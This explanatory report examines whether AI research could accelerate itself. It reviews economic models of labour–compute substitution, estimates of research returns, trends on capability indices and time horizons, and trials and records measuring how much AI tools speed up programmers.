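The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. When chips become 1% cheaper relative to staff, a cost-minimising company raises its compute per researcher by about σ%. At σ = 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough clever planning can make up for a shortage of experiments.

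When the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements and ρ is negative. As labour grows without limit, the term with L shrinks to zero and only compute counts. If the two inputs start out equal and have equal weights, unlimited labour can raise effective research by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). That is 32 for σ = 0.83 (ρ ≈ −0.2) and 2 for σ = 0.5. As σ approaches zero, the gain from extra labour does too. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar figure of about 30 for ρ = −0.2, with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers.

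Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the condition for a self-sustaining loop depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, AI labour cannot sustain an explosion on fixed compute unless each advance makes the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have caused one. They consider this exception fairly implausible.

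Their condition is about whether growth can continue without limit. Over a few years, how far research can speed up before it reaches a limit may matter more, because a laboratory that could work thirty times faster before it ran short of experiments would still change the world.

Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, which complicates the argument. If researchers can keep testing ideas on models of the same capability as before, doubling efficiency lets them run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Because both inputs grow, it hardly matters that they are complements. If they must instead test each idea at nearly the scale of the newest model, they lose the gain in experiments, because better software also makes the newest model more capable, and the models they test on must become more capable too.

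Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on this point. Researchers can extrapolate from very small training runs to much larger ones, but some methods work well only at large scale.

### One data set, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how companies had divided their spending between compute and staff. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years from 2014 to 2024. Headcounts came from a commercial database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to staff. The more the companies increased their compute per employee in response, the higher σ must be.

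The baseline analysis estimates σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier-scale experiments a company could afford changes the estimate to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements. The estimates differ because, although each unit of compute became cheaper, the largest training runs grew so much that the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages.

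Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The exact share matters only if it changed over time, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

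The baseline estimate of σ is also less certain than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that is decisive in their own theory. With data from 2020 onwards only, the estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which does not rule out a value below 1. They also treat all the labour in their data as human, and AI researchers might need more or fewer experiments than people do.

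### What researchers have measured for r

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both measured in doublings per year. The result depends heavily on the estimates used, and Cunningham and colleagues list several published ones. If pretraining methods become three times as efficient each year and laboratory staff grows 2.5-fold, r is about 1.2. If research effort also includes compute, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and compute makes up two thirds of the cost, r is almost exactly 1. An estimate of tenfold yearly gains across all of model development gives an r of 2.5 if research effort includes only staff. An estimate of 1.5-fold gains for small models gives 0.4.

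This shortcut can mislead even when the figures are good. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found that the shortcut overestimates the returns for computer chess, probably by a lot. They estimated r statistically for five kinds of software. Ho and Whitfill later did something similar for three subfields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, using the number of people publishing in each subfield as a stand-in for research labour.

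| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.825 | – |
| | Computer vision | – | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| | Reinforcement learning | – | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| | Solvers for logic problems | – | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| | Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | – | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three subfields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.73 to 2.09; 0.38 to 2.71; 1.07 to 3.21 |

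Most of these intervals include values both above and below 1. The estimate for chess, where Erdil and colleagues had the best data, is below 1. Chess programs and logic solvers also differ from the large neural networks that matter here. Ho and Whitfill emphasise how shaky the data and assumptions in this debate are, and ask for experiments to replace them.

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would accelerate if such numbers held. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster than today, so a year's worth at today's pace would take five weeks.

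This calculation is optimistic about speed because the averaged estimates imply that doubling the researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas duplicated work would make the rate less than double. If doubling the researchers exactly doubles the rate and r stays the same, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, so this forecast depends much more on the value of r than on this assumption.

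The historical estimates of r could be too high or too low. Researchers made their past discoveries while compute was growing rapidly, and some methods, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), help only at large scale. Estimates that credit all of this progress to labour are too high for a world with fixed chips. But most estimates could also be too low, because they cover only pretraining and leave out later improvements, such as reinforcement learning and better tools for the model to use. They may also undervalue intelligence. A brilliant researcher can find ideas that no number of mediocre ones would, so more capable AI could contribute more than the equivalent number of extra copies.

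Davidson and Houlden tried to correct for these problems one at a time. They began with 1.4, an estimate for computer vision by the research institute Epoch AI:

- They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
- They raised it to 4 for improvements made after pretraining.
- They lowered it to 3, because experiment compute would no longer be growing.
- They lowered it again to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick the easy ideas that each new scale of hardware makes available.
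- They subtracted another 0.5, on the assumption that returns will have worsened by 2030.

The result is a median r of 1.2, and they treat anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as possible. They estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. That probability follows almost entirely from the range, since about 58% of it lies above 1 on their logarithmic scale. The list is useful because it shows how many separate judgements go into r. A modest change to any of them would move the median below 1.

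### When AI does only part of the research

The newest estimate, from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the assumption of full automation. It divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Better AI helps by doing more work with the same chips on tasks it can already perform (efficiency) and by taking over further tasks (capability).

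Tadepalli shows that neither kind of improvement is enough by itself. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit research output. With his value for how well work on one task can substitute for work on another, AI that performs half of all tasks can raise research output to at most about six times what people achieve alone, however many copies run. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370 times. If AI only becomes more capable, the fixed supply of chips has to cover more tasks and does less work on each.

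He therefore calculates two returns, both of which must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled every four to seven months. He combines this trend with how human completion times vary across tasks and estimates a capability return of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). For efficiency, he estimates a return of 1.07 from published studies (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52).

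When he drew all the inputs at random from their ranges, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws, so it is more likely to be the obstacle. The result depends mostly on how fast AI becomes more efficient, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, almost twice as much as knowing everything else in the model exactly.

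Tadepalli's model covers only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. He states that it does not describe shortages of training or experiment compute, so the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate for frontier-scale experiments is right, a shortage of experiments would stop the loop even in many of the draws where both returns exceed 1.

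## How to test whether capabilities are improving faster

Nobody has measured the returns to AI research well enough to say whether the loop can sustain itself. It is easier to check whether AI capabilities are improving faster than before, because developers and evaluators publish test scores for almost every important model. A sound check has five steps:

1. Choose a measure that covers both the earlier and the later period.
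2. Fix the baseline period before looking at the results.
3. Fit a line to the scores in each period and divide the later slope by the earlier one.
4. Report an interval for that ratio as well as a best estimate.
5. Repeat the calculation with other break dates and other sets of models.

The order matters because models come out at irregular intervals and some are much better than the last. An analyst who has already seen the scores can almost always find an acceleration by starting the later period just before a big release. Repeating the calculation guards against the same problem, because an acceleration that disappears when one model is dropped was not a trend.

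### What a point on the index means

A single benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, rarely covers a long enough period. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%, and neither group's scores reveal much about its pace. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks, 37 by the count of Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

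Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* describes how the institute estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. A model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. This sounds circular, but a computer can search for the values that best fit all the scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through models that took both. Statistical models of this kind come from educational testing and have the form:

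expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose each ten-point gain in ability multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark by nine. A model ten points below the benchmark's difficulty scores 10%, one level with it scores 50%, one ten points above scores 90%, and one twenty points above scores about 99%. The steps in ability are equal, but the score rises by 40, 40 and then about 9 percentage points.

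Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. A point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models and has no meaning outside the index. Comparing slopes on the ECI assumes that a point near 160 represents as much progress as a point near 130. If the scale squeezes the top scores together, it will hide an acceleration, and if it stretches them apart, steady progress will look like an acceleration.

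### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch kept the 17 that set a record on its capabilities index when released, then tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend in the trend. The best fit put the bend on 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which Epoch reports as a speed-up of about 90%.

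A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared them using two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. When Epoch resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line still scored better in about 80% of the samples on one score and 90% on the other. But the 90% confidence intervals are wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

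If AI is speeding up its own development, the capability curve should keep getting steeper rather than bend once. Epoch AI could not tell these patterns apart in the 2025 data because it had compared the bent line only with a straight one. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that, like Solomonoff's, reaches infinity. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the test.

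On three of four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers train it to do so with reinforcement learning. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the report could not rule out continuing acceleration. Using data to September 2026, Epoch found that the record scores of reasoning models had risen in a straight line for nearly two years, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others.

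OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after Epoch's best estimate for the date of the bend. This gap isn't evidence against reasoning models as the explanation, because Epoch's bent line has to be continuous and so can't show a sudden jump. On the later data, the line for reasoning models starts almost five points above the line for other models, and the two meet only if the upper line is extended back to about February 2024. A continuous fit would therefore place the bend too early.

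Within a few months, companies introduced reasoning models, expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more computation on each answer, and Epoch does not try to separate the effects. AI's help with research is an unlikely cause at that date, because even the models of early 2025 slowed experienced open-source programmers down, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes.

The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not trained them for such conditions. WeirdML is a weak test of acceleration because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Still, the three measures that did accelerate all depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning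 works best, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while its share was small, but after that it can grow only about as fast as their total compute.

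### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150.0. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, scores 167. The gain is 17 points in 392 days:

17 ÷ (392 ÷ 365) = 15.8 points a year

This is 1.9 times the pre-April 2024 rate of 8.3 points a year, but it shows no acceleration over the rate after that date, which was 15.5 points a year (a ratio of 1.0).

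Astra also provides a real test of the trend. Epoch's trend line, fitted to records up to June 2026, predicts a score of 165.3 for Astra's release date, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's score is well inside that interval. If the frontier's pace had doubled in October 2025, the score would have reached about 178 by then. The index is therefore good evidence against a recent doubling in the pace of public models as a group. It can't exclude a speed-up of 10% or 20%, which would have produced a score very close to Astra's.

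Growth rates measured over shorter periods are erratic. The index rose at 6 points a year between the records of April and June 2026, and at 19 points a year between those of June and September. Each record is uncertain by about three points either way, so a rate measured over two or three months is mostly noise.

The choice of models also matters. OpenAI made ten of the thirteen record-setting reasoning models in Epoch's data, so the frontier mainly tracks one company. Anthropic may well have sped up even though the frontier as a whole did not. Its models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the second period runs to late July, when Claude Opus 5 failed to beat Fable, the rate is 19. These are rough slopes between pairs of models, and some of the later gain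 was catching up, since Anthropic began the second period three points behind the leader.

Combining companies can also create an acceleration that none of them has. Todd likes to use revenue as a measure of capability because it is hard to game, and he found that the revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total speeds up even if both companies keep growing at the same rates. (Anthropic's growth did also jump in early 2026.)

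### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit than the ECI. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. The curve is shallow. Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours for 50% success but only one hour for 80%. A 14-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for 14 hours or replace a person for that long.

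Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so analysts quote a doubling time, which depends heavily on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives estimates from a revised task set, with longer tasks added and flawed ones removed. Greenblatt's earlier estimates, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), used the older tasks.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
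|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Greenblatt | 2024 only | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| | 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |

METR's three figures come from the same data and differ only in where the line starts. The estimate for 2024 has also changed a lot as tasks and models were added. METR first suggested a speed-up based on only six data points.

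The choice of last model in a series also has a large effect on the estimated doubling time. On the older tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes on 24 November, which is a doubling every 115 days. If the series stops five days earlier, at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with 162 minutes, the doubling time is 175 days.

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical model, and its estimates of recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% drop equals about a month of progress. The correction matters when quoting a particular model's horizon, but it barely changes the slope over two years.

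A larger problem is that METR has too few difficult tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, it needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, and METR reported in early 2026 that even the enlarged set was nearly saturated, so the estimates for the strongest models depend on a handful of very long tasks. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 already ran from 1.8 to 20 hours. Globaia notes that METR flags estimates above 16 hours as less reliable. A reported rise from 16 to 32 hours would therefore be poor evidence that capability had doubled.

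The time-horizon scale may also distort the trend at its lower end. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them 30. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The time horizon of Anthropic's best models rose from 6 minutes to 30 between February and October 2024, so some of that year's apparent speed-up may come from the scale.

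Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR handles failed human attempts and tasks that few people tried. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the times by the same factor raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length could change the slope, for instance if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that.

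In November 2026, METR released a new set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faster improvement in coding therefore doesn't show that all the skills AI research needs are improving faster.

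On the day of METR's release, Ramez Naam published *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses figures from OpenAI and Google on their staff's use of AI. He argues that horizons in real work are far shorter than the benchmarks suggest. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart would predict. The growth rate matters more to his argument, because a constant gap between tests and real work would leave the pace unchanged. But four months is a short period, and he had almost no comparable data from Anthropic.

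### When a benchmark fills up quickly

Models quickly approaching the maximum score on a benchmark is the most striking sign of progress and one of the hardest to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. By the ARC Prize Foundation's measurements, the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in late July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September. The score rose by about 7 percentage points a month until late July and 24 a month after that, which looks like a threefold acceleration.

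The odds of success, by contrast, grew at a fairly steady rate. They rose from about 0.005 to 0.43 in four months, then to 1.68 in six weeks, roughly tripling each month in both periods. When a model improves at a steady pace, its benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. An analyst who plots percentages can therefore mistake the middle of the curve for an explosion and the top for a plateau.

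To measure a change of pace, the scores must also come from the same harness, the software that connects the model to the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* explains that the 62.7% and the 99.9% come from the same model with different harnesses. The gap between those two scores is larger than the gain from July to September.

Saturation shows that models can now do something they could not do before, which is informative if the task matters. But the benchmark can no longer measure progress, and saturating it is little evidence of how fast capabilities are improving overall, because designers choose tasks that current models fail and developers then work on those tasks. If developers train models on similar puzzles, scores can rise much faster than ability at anything else. This tuning also affects the ECI somewhat, because the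 index combines benchmarks that developers care about.

Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in December 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure that does not saturate in this way, and published the figures for its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A company can calculate it for every model without writing new tests. But base models have not yet had most of their reinforcement learning, so perplexity would miss much of the work that probably caused the 2024 bend.

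### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump or a trend?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, it represented about six months of progress. Anthropic calculated that its trend had become 1.9 times steeper if it placed the break at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times steeper if it placed the break one model later. Moving the break by less than three months more than doubled the estimate because a single model determined most of the later slope.

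Outside analysts converted the result to Epoch's scale and got about 161, though Todd had heard this was slightly too high. Epoch's trend line for that week is 159.6, with an upper bound of about 164. On this scale, Mythos was at most a few weeks ahead of the trend.

Todd considered four explanations for the result on Anthropic's index:

- It was chance, or Anthropic was catching up after a period behind the trend.
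- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model.
- Models were learning general skills of planning and error correction, which would make ever longer tasks easier.
- AI was helping Anthropic's researchers so much that they progressed three times as fast.

He found the first two most plausible. A company can get gains sooner by training a much larger model once, but it can't enlarge its models by the same factor every two months. Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human research.

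Todd suggested checking whether the next one or two big releases also scored above the trend. They did, but only slightly. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.6 points above Epoch's line in April, and Claude Fable 5 scored half a point above it in June. If Anthropic had kept up three times the normal pace from February, Fable would have scored about 169 instead of 162.5. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos, scored only 155.9. These scores fit a one-time jump better than a lasting tripling of the pace.

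Todd also wanted to see Mythos's time horizon at 80% success. He expected about 6 hours, which would again be six months of progress in two months. The 50% horizon couldn't serve as a test because he estimated it at around 40 hours, longer than any task in METR's set, and METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours. The two indices may also measure different things. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and autonomous tasks, while Epoch's contains more difficult mathematics. He thinks coding and autonomous tasks matter more for a feedback loop, so a jump in Anthropic's index would deserve attention even if Epoch's public index hardly moved.

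### Models the public cannot see

The public record also leaves out models that companies use internally before releasing them, or never release. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's data from Anthropic included three such models, all better than any public one. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise improved at an unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, with the internal models included, measured an acceleration of 1.9 since October 2025. The index it used, the AECI, relies mostly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks and can't be compared directly with Epoch's.

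Including unreleased models helps only if the analyst dates old and new models in the same way. Suppose a company gains 15 points every year and always releases its models three months after finishing them. An analyst who dates the old models by release and the newest by completion will count the last year's gain as if it took nine months, and find a rate of 20 points a year, 1.33 times the true one. Public data can instead understate progress, because the public frontier will rise more slowly than the one inside the laboratories if companies begin to hold their best models back for longer. Zvi, in *AI #195*, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the ECI, but a tie between released models doesn't show how far ahead either company's unreleased models are.

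## How to measure how much AI speeds up programmers and researchers

Test scores show what a model can do. They don't show how much faster it makes the people who are building its successor. To measure that uplift, an analyst has to compare someone's work with AI to the same person's work without it, and can only ever observe one of the two. The main kinds of evidence fill this gap in different ways. From strongest to weakest, they are:

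1. Randomised trials, in which chance decides which tasks people do with AI. The other tasks show how the work would have gone without it.
2. Records of work, such as logs of code changes, from before and after people start using AI. Anything else that changed in the meantime can distort the comparison.
3. Surveys, in which people guess how they would have done without AI.
4. Shares of code that AI wrote, which involve no comparison at all.

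The trials tested volunteers outside the AI companies, mostly with models that are now old. Nearly all the evidence from inside the companies is of the weaker kinds.

### Two randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants were experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. They worked on large, mature projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers were free to ignore it, but most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They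 completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, METR could measure the time to finish it instead of counting output. Those counts can mislead, because AI can lead programmers to write longer code or split one change into several without achieving more. When AI was allowed, the developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so a study that counted lines would have reported a large gain.

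Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The slowdown result is out of date, because those models are far behind today's. It also applied to a particular setting. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects and the size of the code both contributed to the slowdown, and they thought AI might substantially speed up work on small new projects. The developers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is more relevant today, because it casts doubt on every survey that asks people to estimate their own speedup.

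METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, collecting data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers even the central estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

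Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to 12 minutes each and makes no difference to the others, so the total falls from 20 hours to 11. If the developer leaves the five faster tasks out of the trial, the measured effect of AI is zero.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. But it had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some off for reasons unrelated to how much AI helped them. Timing the work had become harder too, because people did other tasks while an AI agent was running. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that the missing tasks would have raised the average, but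 nobody can work out by how much using only the tasks developers submitted.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that it would choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

### Records of work

Studies based on work records avoid the problem of refusal, because nobody has to give up AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers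 and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer adopted it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. If the whole company began splitting its work into smaller pull requests, for example, the subtraction would remove the effect of that change. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

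Even this is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare AI adopters only with people who had not yet adopted it, give 1.14 and 1.18 times, and neither result is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. However, developers chose how much to use AI, so heavy use may partly be a result of high output. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, which makes it a favourable case.

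The developers do not seem to have met the target by gaming it. Splitting work into more pull requests would have made each one smaller, but the median size grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Code review suffered, however. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not revert a larger share of its changes, but that measure of quality misses many defects.

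AI raised output by 44% in repositories (code collections) that the company had created since 2022. In older repositories, the gain was 12% and not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down in mature projects. An AI company's code is mostly recent, so its staff may gain more than METR's volunteers did.

Knowing whether each better model raised output further would be especially useful for understanding the feedback loop. He and colleagues tried to measure this using the dates of three model releases. As a check, they added a fictitious release in August 2025, and its apparent effect was as large as those of the real ones. Output and AI use were both rising so steadily that almost any date would have looked like a turning point.

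*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared generations of AI tools using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. The study matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete code as a person types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

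The gains shrink at each step from typing code towards finished software:

| Measure of output | With all AI tools, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This makes the two strong complements, so more output from one stage adds little without more human effort at the next.

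Agents that work alone cannot release software directly, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, so the figure for releases omits any contribution from them. A release may also contain more than it used to, so counting releases could miss part of the gain. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in how much people use new apps. Although the supply of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they studied, total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any marketplace.

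The final steps are different in AI research, where an internal tool doesn't need many customers but researchers still have to run experiments and interpret the results. The study supports the idea that a large gain at the start of a process can become a small one by the end, but we can't use it to estimate how small the gain would be in a laboratory.

Transcripts of people's sessions with coding agents can also be used to estimate how much time AI saves. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. But the staff had chosen to use an agent for these tasks, and some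 of the tasks might never have been worth doing by hand.

### What staff say about themselves

Surveys can reach people inside AI companies who haven't been part of a trial. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, and its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR suspects that its staff had its earlier trial in mind.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests. According to the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, the employees estimated their own productivity gains at between 30% and 700%. The mean was 152%, or about 2.5 times the output. Removing the highest answer would lower the mean gain to about 115%.

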